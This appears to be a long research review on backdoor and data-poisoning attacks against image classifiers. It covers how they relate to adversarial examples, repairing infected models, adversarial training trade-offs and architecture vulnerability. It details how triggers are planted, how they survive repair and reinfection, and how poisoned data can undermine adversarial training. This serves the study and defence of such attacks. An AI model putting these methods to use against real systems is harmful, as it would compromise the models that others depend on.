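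On CIFAR-10, every backdoor's target class received more than an even share of the errors, but only the warp's share came close to the 40% that Niu and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-100, PGD sent fewer than 8% of images to the target class for every trigger except reduced colour depth. For the patch and the warp, that was still several times an even share, but other classes received about as many images, so guessing that the most common wrong class is the backdoor's target would often be wrong.

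The researchers then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the change that PGD makes inside the network with the backdoor direction. In one of the middle layers of the CIFAR-100 networks, images that PGD moved into the target class had an average similarity of 0.68 for the warp and 0.80 for reduced colour depth. For images that ended up in other classes, the averages were −0.13 and 0.23. For the patch, the two averages were 0.05 and 0.06, so the attack was apparently not using the backdoor. A difference did appear in the final layers, but one would be expected there anyway for images classified as the target class.

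This suggests that PGD can exploit a backdoor when the trigger is faint, because a small perturbation can have the same effect as the trigger inside the network. A perturbation within a budget of 0.03 can't imitate a bright patch. It doesn't have to reproduce the trigger, though, since the warp also exceeds that budget. A faint trigger isn't always enough either. PGD sent 69.5% of Tiny ImageNet images to the target class for the faint image-specific pattern, but only two of 3,200 CIFAR-100 images for a backdoor of the same type.

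Attacks that start from triggered images give a more consistent result. After 15 steps of PGD, between about 20% and 50% of the triggered CIFAR-100 images returned to their true class, compared with about 1% if the new labels were spread evenly across the other classes. In the later layers, the change pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, even for images that ended up in some other class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites a 2025 finding by Yin and colleagues that triggered images need more PGD steps than clean ones before their label changes. The new measurements suggest that PGD uses those extra steps to undo the backdoor. The return to the true class is perhaps not very surprising, since the trigger leaves most of the image unchanged. This test can identify a triggered image, but a defender who has only clean images can't use it to check whether a model contains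 a backdoor.

The contrast between faint triggers and patches also appears in the weights. The researchers checked whether a network's early layers were unusually closely aligned with the output for one class. This check, which needed no images, easily detected the warp and the reduced colour depth but missed the optimised patch.

### Natural triggers in untampered models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet and found 315 natural triggers. They also found natural triggers in adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The ResNet-50 result is consistent with the bound, because a natural trigger can exceed the perturbation budget used in training.

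Natural triggers make it hard to tell from a backdoor test whether someone tampered with the model. A pattern that sends 90% of images to one class could have come from an attacker or from ordinary training. The test still shows whether an attacker could control the model, because the pattern works either way. The definition of backdoor risk also doesn't depend on where the trigger came from.

One way to tell a planted backdoor from a natural trigger is to train a clean model the same way, as Xu and colleagues did, and see whether the pattern works on it too. This requires trustworthy training data, which the user of a downloaded model rarely has. Neural Cleanse, an older detection method, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Natural triggers can cause false alarms in such a method, and it can also miss real backdoors. When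 Wei and colleagues included it in their CIFAR-10 experiments, it left two of seven infected models unchanged with one architecture and four of seven with another. The method changes only models it classifies as infected, so it presumably classified these as clean. Some backdoors are designed so that no practical test of a model's answers can reveal them.

### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

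If an infected model's adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender who doesn't know the trigger could use them as substitutes. Niu and colleagues generated adversarial examples against the infected model, gave them their correct labels and trained the model on them briefly. This teaches the model to assign many different labels to images that resemble triggered ones, which breaks the trigger's association with the target class. Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data, by contrast, can make a backdoor more effective.

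With 5% of the clean training data, the method cut the success rates of five CIFAR-10 backdoors from 99–100% to between 0.5% and 1.4%. The adversarial examples may account for only part of this drop, because further training on ordinary clean images alone cut the rates to between 4% and 13%. The ten-class ImageNet subset provides stronger evidence, because ordinary further training left the success rates of a patch backdoor at 95.84% and a striped-trigger backdoor at 63.56%, while training on adversarial examples reduced them to 1.69% and 0.70%.

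Wei and colleagues use only shared adversarial examples, which fool both the infected model and the copy under repair. In each round, they use PGD to find changes that do this and make the two models' outputs as similar as possible. They then train the copy to give less probability to the infected model's wrong answer. On Tiny ImageNet, a blended backdoor still succeeded 38.03% of the time after ordinary adversarial training on the same clean data, and the model's accuracy was 46.39%. With the shared examples, the backdoor succeeded 0.02% of the time and accuracy was 51.47%. When they kept the new training step but used ordinary adversarial examples, the backdoor succeeded 69.22% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on which adversarial examples are used, and most of an infected model's adversarial examples may have little to do with its backdoor.

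The method failed against the WaNet warp on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger, which averages 0.348 and exceeds their budget of 0.2. But a white patch can also exceed 0.2 by a wide margin, and the method reduced the patch backdoor's success rate on the same dataset from 100% to 0.53%. So the repair can work on triggers outside the budget, and trigger size alone doesn't explain when it succeeds. The success against patches also seems to conflict with the transformer experiments, in which adversarial examples did not rely on a patch backdoor. The repair experiments used convolutional networks and a budget more than six times as large. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and testing both budgets on both kinds of network would help show which one does.

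A low attack success rate after the repair can also hide a remaining weakness. In one CIFAR-10 network that Wei and colleagues repaired, the patch sent only 0.08% of images to the target class, but the network classified just 32.77% of images with the patch correctly and put about two-thirds in other wrong classes. The training objective permits this because the repaired model can satisfy it either by being right or by making a different mistake from the infected model.

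Niu and colleagues tried to fix both vulnerabilities at once and partly succeeded. For a blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, their full method reduced attack success from 100% to 0.55% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.24% to 59.35%. But when they added its parts to a simpler version one at a time, each part mainly improved one kind of robustness. The simpler version had an attack success rate of 1.15% and an accuracy under PGD of 50.64%. Adding a step that makes the model unlearn suspected poisoned images cut attack success to 0.48% but left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged, at 50.67%. Adding a filter for poisoned images in the repair data raised accuracy under PGD to 61.13% but lowered attack success only to 1.02%.

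### Backdoors that survive the repair

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why such repairs fail. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. This is normally a problem, but a defender wants the network to forget its backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the model's history as three successive tasks: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. They call the unlearning complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images.

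They analyse this with an approximation in which the network's output changes linearly with its parameters. Learning the backdoor moves the parameters in one direction, and learning the clean task moves them in another. To unlearn the backdoor completely, the repair should move the parameters directly opposite to the backdoor direction and at right angles to the clean one. The ideal adversarial example for this repair is an image that a clean model would still classify correctly but that the infected model puts in the target class. Many adversarial examples don't meet this condition. For instance, PGD rarely reached the target class in most of the CIFAR-100 transformers.

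If the two directions overlap, even a perfect choice of adversarial examples can't fully solve the problem, because any step that removes the backdoor also damages the clean task. Zhu and colleagues found that existing defences struggled most with such entangled backdoors. Two of their examples, SIG and Narcissus, are clean-label attacks, in which the network can learn the trigger as another feature of the target class.

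After treatment with the method of Wei and colleagues, the SIG attack, which uses faint stripes, still succeeded 35.22% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network. Wei and colleagues had reported 1.67% for the same attack on a similar architecture, so the result evidently depends on the set-up. An earlier method that unlearns universal perturbations did far worse, leaving success rates of 93.62% for SIG and 99.68% for Narcissus.

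Zhu and colleagues also found that repaired models were easy to reinfect. They trained the models for a few more epochs on data with a small number of poisoned images, which clean models largely resist. After repair with Wei and colleagues' method, this retraining raised the success rate of a patch backdoor from 3.0% to 96.9%, and the average over ten backdoors from 10.83% to 77.73%. When they instead repaired the same models using the real triggered images, which a defender wouldn't normally have, the average after retraining was only 10.04%.

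A backdoor's fast return doesn't prove that the repair left part of it in place, because some triggers may be easy to learn. One of the ten backdoors, which uses artificial reflections as its trigger, returned to 70.80% even after the repair with real triggered images.

A second test avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain the model. The attacker only queries the repaired model and uses its outputs to construct, for each image, a perturbation that makes the model predict the target class again. This worked on 45.74% of images on average after repair with Wei and colleagues' method, against 1.47% after repair with real triggered images. If ordinary adversarial vulnerability were the only cause, the attack should have worked about equally well on both repaired models. It seems more likely that the perturbations exploited remains of the backdoor that the original trigger no longer activated.

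Zhu and colleagues designed their own method to find adversarial examples closer to the ideal. In the version that doesn't need to know the target class, average success after retraining was 12.48%, and the query attack worked on 5.75% of images. As their theory predicts, the method also lowers accuracy on clean images, which fell from an average of 89.91% to 85.60% over eight backdoors in the CIFAR-10 network. The loss was sometimes much larger in a vision transformer, where removing a blended backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 95.32% to 73.03%.

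## Whether training against perturbations makes a model easier to poison

Adversarial examples can help a defender repair a model that already contains a backdoor. But Weng and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial training on poisoned data from the start made networks more resistant to small perturbations and much easier to backdoor than ordinary training did. Later experiments with other triggers and perturbations found that adversarial training made networks harder to backdoor. Whether the training perturbations can disrupt the trigger explains much of the disagreement.

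### The trade-off on three datasets

Weng and colleagues added a patch to the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class and all still correctly labeled. The patch measured 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained two networks of the same architecture on the poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training against PGD. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

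| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attack was deliberately weak, since plain clean-label patches tend to work poorly against ordinary training. When the attacker also changed the labels, the patch succeeded against ordinary training 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% of the time on ImageNet. An attacker who can mislabel images therefore gains almost nothing from the defender's adversarial training, so the trade-off matters mainly when the attacker has to keep the labels believable.

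Adversarial training also raised the success rate of weaker backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9% with 1% of the data poisoned, and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger. In a supplement, Weng and colleagues found similar increases with an L2 budget and with networks that had twice as many filters per layer. Training against a weaker adversarial attack had a smaller effect. Training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large gradient step where PGD takes several small ones, raised the backdoor's success rate on ImageNet only from 3.9% to 18.8%.

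Certified training gave a similar result. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each neuron could take if every pixel varied within the budget, and trains the network to classify the image correctly across the whole range. When the network does, no attack within the budget can work on that image. On MNIST, certified training raised backdoor success from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success was already 99.9% on the ordinary network, so they cut the poisoned share to 0.5%. Certified training then raised success from 81.8% to 100%, though the certified network's clean accuracy was only 50.8%.

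Adversarial training also seemed to help one backdoor defence. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a backdoor's trigger and can then train the model to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of a complex watermark trigger to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only to 39.3% in an ordinary one. However, the attacker had changed labels only in the ordinary network's data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

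### Robust and non-robust features

To explain the trade-off, Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on robust features, and that a trigger is a robust feature the attacker has tied to the target label. An adversarially trained network should therefore learn the trigger more readily.

The distinction comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

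average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change:

average of [ the minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose one input value always equals the label and another always equals 0.02 times the label. Both predict the label perfectly, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 1. When the label is 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 can only reduce the first value to 0.97, but can push the second from 0.02 to −0.01, where it indicates the wrong class. The ordinary training objective gives no reason to favor the first feature, but adversarial training does, because PGD keeps reversing the second and any reliance on it raises the loss.

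Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in another class, then labelled it with that class. The new labels all looked wrong to people. Yet a network trained only on these images classified normal test images well, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that help to recognise the new class in real pictures. They also built a training set that mainly kept the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack, although it was never trained on adversarial examples.

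Other researchers dispute how far non-robust features explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as normal image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes. None of this much weakens the explanation of the trade-off, which requires only that adversarial training discourages features a small perturbation can reverse.

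### How well the explanation fits the data

A patch is clearly a robust feature under the formal definition, because a perturbation of 8/255 can neither erase nor create it. But Weng and colleagues also tested a trigger they describe as non-robust, which sets the blue values in a small region to zero. Adversarial training raised that trigger's success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

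If this trigger is non-robust, their explanation is incomplete. But it is non-robust mainly in the sense that people find it hard to see. In an area where blue is at half strength, setting it to zero changes each blue value by 0.5, about 16 times the perturbation budget. A model could therefore still detect the missing blue after adversarial training, so the trigger may well be robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

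The denoising results are harder to explain. Denoising layers smooth a network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, adding them without adversarial training raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. On MNIST, adversarial training alone gave 93.4% accuracy under PGD and 67.2% backdoor success. Adding denoising layers lowered accuracy under PGD slightly, to 90.6%, but cut backdoor success to 20.8%. So backdoor success can rise sharply without any gain in robustness, and it can differ greatly between two networks that are almost equally robust.

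Ordinary networks, trained without any method that favours robust features, can also start to associate a planted pattern with a class after very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled training images of one class. They then counted the test images for which the pattern raised that class's predicted probability by more than 0.1. With a strong random pattern covering the whole image, the count rose markedly when one to three of the 50,000 or more training images carried it. This measure is more sensitive than attack success, because the predicted class needn't change.

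There is little direct evidence for the explanation. Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on shapes that people would recognise. They showed only one clean and one poisoned image. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, where they presented the work, one reviewer considered this analysis too weak to establish a cause. Another wanted results for partly robust networks, to show whether backdoor success rises steadily with robustness. The same reviewer objected that PGD attacks of only 5 to 10 steps could overstate robustness. Using more steps might lower the reported accuracy under attack, but it wouldn't change the measured backdoor success.

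A third reviewer pointed out that 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, and that few attackers could poison that much. The experiments with 1% partly address this objection. The reviewer also asked what 5% meant for ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, one class holds about 0.1% of the images, so 5% of the dataset can't have come from a single target class. After seeing more experiments, the reviewer accepted that the trade-off was real but still wanted a better explanation of its source.

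Adversarial training may make a model easier to poison partly because it makes images harder to classify by the objects in them. Turner and colleagues used PGD to make their poisoned images hard to learn from, and adversarial training does something similar to every image in the dataset. It disturbs the object's features but leaves a bright trigger patch almost intact. In the linear example with the score w·x + v·z, a model can classify correctly labelled data perfectly with v at 0. Once perturbations shrink w·x, some positive examples become hard to classify, and a positive v lowers the loss on those that carry the trigger.

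This would explain why stronger training attacks tend to have larger effects. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues found that the backdoor success rate rose from 17.2% with ordinary training to 37.7% with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.15, and to 67.2% at a budget of 0.3. It would also explain why the trade-off is so visible for clean-label attacks, since with dirty labels the network has to learn the trigger anyway.

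### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Weng and colleagues mostly tested small patches as triggers and trained against changes in pixel values. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) varied both the trigger and the perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, using L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

With a clean-label 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the images, they saw the same trade-off at first. Backdoor success rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, backdoor success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy also fell, to about 70%. An experimenter who stopped at 12/255 would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about larger budgets.

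Spatial adversarial training worked much better against patches. In this method, the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the network trains on the distorted images. With a small spatial budget, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero and clean accuracy was about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the distortion breaks up the patch. A small shift can destroy a 3×3 checkerboard while hardly affecting the outline of a dog.

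Triggers that cover the whole image showed the reverse pattern. Training with an L∞ budget of 4/255 nearly eliminated the effect of a blended Hello Kitty trigger with α = 0.1. Spatial training failed against it even at the largest budget tested, presumably because a small shift leaves most of a large cartoon recognisable. A faint striped trigger required an L∞ budget of 12/255, and either kind of training worked against the WaNet warp.

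Random changes did much less than adversarial ones. In a 2022 preprint of the same work, Gao and colleagues compared the two at similar levels of clean accuracy:

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch | Adversarial spatial changes | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| 3×3 patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blend | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
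| Blend | Adversarial L∞ changes, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blend | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

The training budget doesn't have to be as large as the trigger. A blend with α = 0.1 can change a pixel by up to 0.1, more than six times the budget that defeated it. The linear example, in which the trigger is z = 3 and the model can fit the poisoned data once v exceeds 2/3, helps to explain this. Suppose the defender trains against changes of up to ε in z alone. The attack can lower z to 3 − ε in the poisoned examples and raise it to ε in the clean negative ones. To classify every example as labelled, the model needs

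2/(3 − ε) < v < 1/ε

With ε = 0.5, v must lie between 0.8 and 2. With ε = 1, which is one-third the size of the trigger, no value of v works, and the model can't use the trigger reliably enough to fit all the data. Below that point, training against perturbations requires a larger v than ordinary training does, so the model has to rely more heavily on the trigger.

This resembles the rise and collapse that Gao and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why the collapse came at 16/255, which is only about one-sixteenth of the contrast in a black-and-white checkerboard. Weng and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 16/255, and their backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time. They had poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share that Gao and colleagues used. This may explain the difference, because when a network can't fit everything, ignoring a few poisoned images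 raises its training loss only slightly, while ignoring half a class raises it a lot. The two groups also used different architectures and training settings, so only an experiment that varied the poisoned share alone could confirm this.

A defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial and L∞ perturbations. In their preprint, this reduced the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 backdoors from 97.24% to 2.44%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, which many users would find unacceptable. The published version also reports that the combination could no longer fully remove a patch backdoor when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data.

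Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about L∞ adversarial training and optimises the poisoned images against it. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, its best success rate against ordinary training was only 48.68%, so a more capable attacker might do better.

### Defending against other kinds of poisoning

Adversarial training has a stronger record against poisoning that has no trigger. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who slightly alter the training images, keep the labels correct and try to ruin the model's accuracy on clean images. If no alteration exceeds ε, then for any classifier

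error rate on the original images ≤ adversarial risk on the altered images at budget ε

Each original image lies within ε of its altered version, so if the classifier misclassifies the original, an adversarial attack on the altered version could find the same error. A defender who lowers adversarial risk on the poisoned data therefore lowers an upper bound on the ordinary error rate.

In practice, adversarial training worked well as a defence. Six attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. With adversarial training, accuracy stayed between 82.84% and 86.74%, about the same as adversarial training achieved on clean data. Random noise hardly helped as a defence. One of the attacks added a faint random pattern to each image, using the same pattern for every image in a class. These patterns work much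 like triggers, but they fit within the budget. Ordinary networks learned the patterns and little else, and their accuracy on clean images fell to 10.12%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training kept it at 84.57%.

Tao and colleagues also showed that adversarial training can fail when its budget doesn't fit the misleading feature. They used images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with both halves indicating the same one of two classes. An ordinary network learns only the digits, which are easier, and its accuracy dropped to 49.1% when the researchers randomised the digits in the test images. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 for every pixel gave 51.6%. When the attack used in training could change the digits freely but not the photographs, accuracy rose to 91.2%. Someone defending against an unknown backdoor couldn't choose such a budget, because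 they wouldn't know which part of the image is misleading.

The inequality covers errors on clean images, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The result of Tao and colleagues is compatible with the trade-off that Weng and colleagues found, although Tao and colleagues contrast the two. The attackers in Tao and colleagues' work stay within the perturbation budget used in training, whereas Weng and colleagues' patches far exceed it.

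Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted adversarial training to poisoning more directly in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. In each training batch, they choose some images as stand-ins for the attacker's targets. They run a few steps of a known poisoning attack, using the network's current weights, to alter the other images and make the network misclassify the stand-ins. They then train the network on all the images with their correct labels.

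They tested this on an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen test image, again without a trigger. When the defender retrained only the last layer, the attack worked in all 20 trials against an undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training reduced its success to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.97% to 77.80%. The new method reduced success to 10% and kept clean accuracy at 88.64%. The two success rates differ by only one trial, so the new method's advantage is its higher accuracy.

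Their experiments with patch backdoors show again how much the match matters. The attacker put a 4×4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the defender trained with other patches:

| Defender's training patches | Success of a noise trigger | Success of a Firefox logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% |
| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% |
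| Patches optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.70% | 79.86% |

Noise patches protected mainly against a noise trigger, while pieces of real images protected against both triggers. The optimised patches did almost nothing, which seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial changes work better than random ones. Geiping and colleagues suspect that the worst patch is hard to find because the search must cover many possible contents and positions. Training on a poor approximation of the worst case may be less useful than training on varied, realistic examples. However, pasting in pieces of other images isn't a general solution. Gao and colleagues found that a similar technique weakened clean-label patch attacks but performed poorly when the attacker had also changed the labels.

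### Poisoned data that undermine adversarial training

An attacker can also poison the training data so that adversarial training fails to protect against adversarial examples. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* by strengthening non-robust features. In the earlier example, an input value equals 0.02 times the label. If the attacker adds 0.03 times the label in the training data, the value becomes 0.05 times the label. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.03 can only reduce it to 0.02 times the label, so the feature looks robust and the network learns to rely on it. In real test images the value is still 0.02 times the label, so a perturbation of 0.03 can reverse its sign.

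Altering every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 50.63% to 37.61%. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. Raising the perturbation budget used in adversarial training to 14/255 increased accuracy under PGD to 52.92% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. The attacker had to control most of the data to do much damage. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.56%. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes another clean-label attack on adversarial training, EntF, which makes the features of different classes hard to tell apart.

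Neither attack uses a trigger, but the result of Tao and colleagues also applies to backdoors. They prove that if the attacker's changes are at most ε and the labels are correct, low adversarial risk on the poisoned data at a budget of 2ε guarantees low adversarial risk on the original data at a budget of ε. A trigger no larger than ε is one of the perturbations this guarantee covers, so it would also fail on most images. In practice, the guarantee is weak because an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still has an adversarial risk of about 50% at the usual budget.

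*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Grond, a backdoor attack whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. In three CIFAR-10 networks of different architectures, L∞ adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the backdoor's success. This is puzzling because such training should work well against this kind of trigger. The trigger may strengthen features that already belong to the target class, in which case a training budget equal to the trigger's size could be too small, as it was for Tao and colleagues. Repeating the test with twice the budget would show whether this is the reason.

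Some forms of adversarial training may create something like a backdoor without an attacker. To save time, developers sometimes train against a single large gradient step, but this can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a budget of 16/255. The trained network had 76.62% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0% under PGD, a multi-step attack. The researchers propose that the single-step perturbations come to contain a common pattern for each class, and that the network learns to classify by that pattern instead of by the image.

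To test this, they added a term to the loss that penalises perturbations for resembling the average for their class. The network then avoided the collapse and kept 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This supports their account, although the extra term could also have stabilised training in some other way. The pattern differs from a planted backdoor because it reveals the image's true class, whereas a backdoor sends every image to a class the attacker chose. The finding also makes the FGSM experiments of Weng and colleagues harder to interpret, because they measured robustness only with FGSM. Some of their networks may have overfitted to that attack without becoming robust in general.

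The experiments by Weng and colleagues, by Gao and colleagues, and on Grond all used convolutional networks. Whether adversarial training affects poisoning in the same way in vision transformers or much larger models is an open question.

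## Whether the same architectures are weak against both attacks

The experiments on adversarial training mostly kept the architecture fixed and changed how the network learned. Architectures may also differ in vulnerability. If the association claim is right, those that are weak against adversarial examples will also tend to be easy to backdoor. The main evidence comes from *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, in which Pang and colleagues compare networks designed by algorithms with networks designed by hand. This comparison is good evidence that the two groups differ in vulnerability, but weaker evidence that one vulnerability predicts the other.

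### Ten search methods and seven hand-designed networks

Each of the ten search methods designs a small block of operations, called a cell, and repeats it to form a network. The seven hand-designed networks include ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. Pang and colleagues trained all 17 for 600 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 60-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The algorithm-designed networks were often slightly more accurate, scoring between 96.7% and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with between 95.1% and 96.8% for the hand-designed ones.

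The researchers measured adversarial vulnerability by running PGD on 1,000 test images from each dataset with a budget of 8/255. The easy version of the attack tried to move each image into the class the network considered second most likely, and the hard version into the least likely class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the algorithm-designed networks more than 90% of the time in the easy version and more than 75% in the hard one. The hand-designed networks were generally more resistant. The gap also appeared with an attack that estimates the gradient using only the network's outputs.

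The algorithm-designed networks also tended to fail on the same images. In the hard version with a budget of 4/255, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven of these networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. The comparison is a little uneven because there were more than seven algorithm-designed networks.

To test poisoning, the researchers gave random labels to up to 40% of the training images and measured how much clean accuracy fell. The algorithm-designed networks lost about 4 percentage points more on average than the hand-designed ones when 20% of CIFAR-100 was relabelled, and the gap grew as more images were relabelled.

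The backdoor attack was TrojanNN, which optimises a patch to activate a few chosen neurons and adjusts the model to respond to it. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded almost every time against most of the algorithm-designed networks and lowered their accuracy on clean images by less than 3 points. It was generally less effective against the hand-designed networks, especially when limited to one neuron.

Random, one of the ten methods, picks a cell at random from the available options. It didn't share the others' consistently high vulnerability to the backdoor, which suggests that the weakness comes from what the search selects rather than from the options themselves. This is a useful control, but it's only one method.

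### Why networks that train quickly might be vulnerable

Pang and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the search methods' tendency to select networks that learn quickly. For example, DARTS, one of the ten methods, approximates the result of full training with a single training step. The researchers argue that these networks have two properties that help attackers.

One is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters θ change:

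‖∇ℒ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖

Here ℒ is the average loss over the training data, and a smaller L means a smoother loss. The other property is low gradient variance. Each training step computes an estimate g of the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the variance is the average of ‖g − average g‖². If the variance is low, almost any batch moves training in the right direction.

The measurements fit this account. Plots of the loss looked flatter for DARTS and another algorithm-designed network than for ResNet and DenseNet. Before training, the gradient variance of the algorithm-designed networks was less than a hundredth of that of the hand-designed ones, but it grew during training.

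A smooth loss should help PGD because the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next, so following it keeps moving the attack in the right direction. This requires the loss to be smooth in the input as well as in the parameters, and the paper's first theorem is meant to connect the two. According to the theorem, if the weights of each layer are normalised, the loss is also smooth in the input, with the smaller constant L/√n, where n is the number of input values.

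The printed proof doesn't establish this. It bounds the size of the input gradient instead of how fast the gradient changes. It also assumes that the absolute values in a row of weights sum to at most 1/√n, but they must sum to at least 1 if the row has length 1, as the normalisation requires. A weaker result holds when the first layer is fully connected. Changing the input then has the same effect on the loss as shifting that layer's biases, so the loss is smooth in the input with a constant of at most L‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector.

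Even a correct theorem of this kind wouldn't show that smooth networks have more adversarial examples. In the linear example, the score w·x + v·z is perfectly smooth whether v is 0 or 1, because its gradient is the same at every input. But the gradient is larger when v is 1, so a small perturbation can move the score further.

The second theorem, which the researchers take from earlier work on optimisation, concerns how well training fits the data:

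expected (final loss − lowest loss) ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² + σ² Σ αₜ²) / Σ (2αₜ − Lαₜ²)

Here θ₀ is the starting setting of the parameters, θ\* is the best setting, αₜ is the step size, and σ² is an upper limit on the gradient variance. If ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² is 100, L is 1 and training takes 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the bound is 0.105 when σ² = 1 and 0.053 when σ² = 0.01. The researchers infer that networks with low gradient variance fit all their training data more closely, including the poisoned part.

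As stated, this theorem omits a condition it needs, which is that the loss is convex. A convex loss has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. The bound also applies to the total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so it can't show that a network fits the wrong labels especially well. The paper doesn't analyze backdoors in detail. The researchers reason that a backdoor attack combines input perturbation with data poisoning, so a network weak against both should be weak against backdoors.

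### What the comparison leaves open

Pang and colleagues conclude that loss smoothness and gradient variance connect the attacks, because an attacker must estimate a gradient and then follow it. PGD and TrojanNN, which optimises its trigger, both work this way. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor by painting white squares on training images, which doesn't require a gradient. The two vulnerabilities may therefore have appeared together partly because the researchers chose a backdoor attack that searches much as PGD does.

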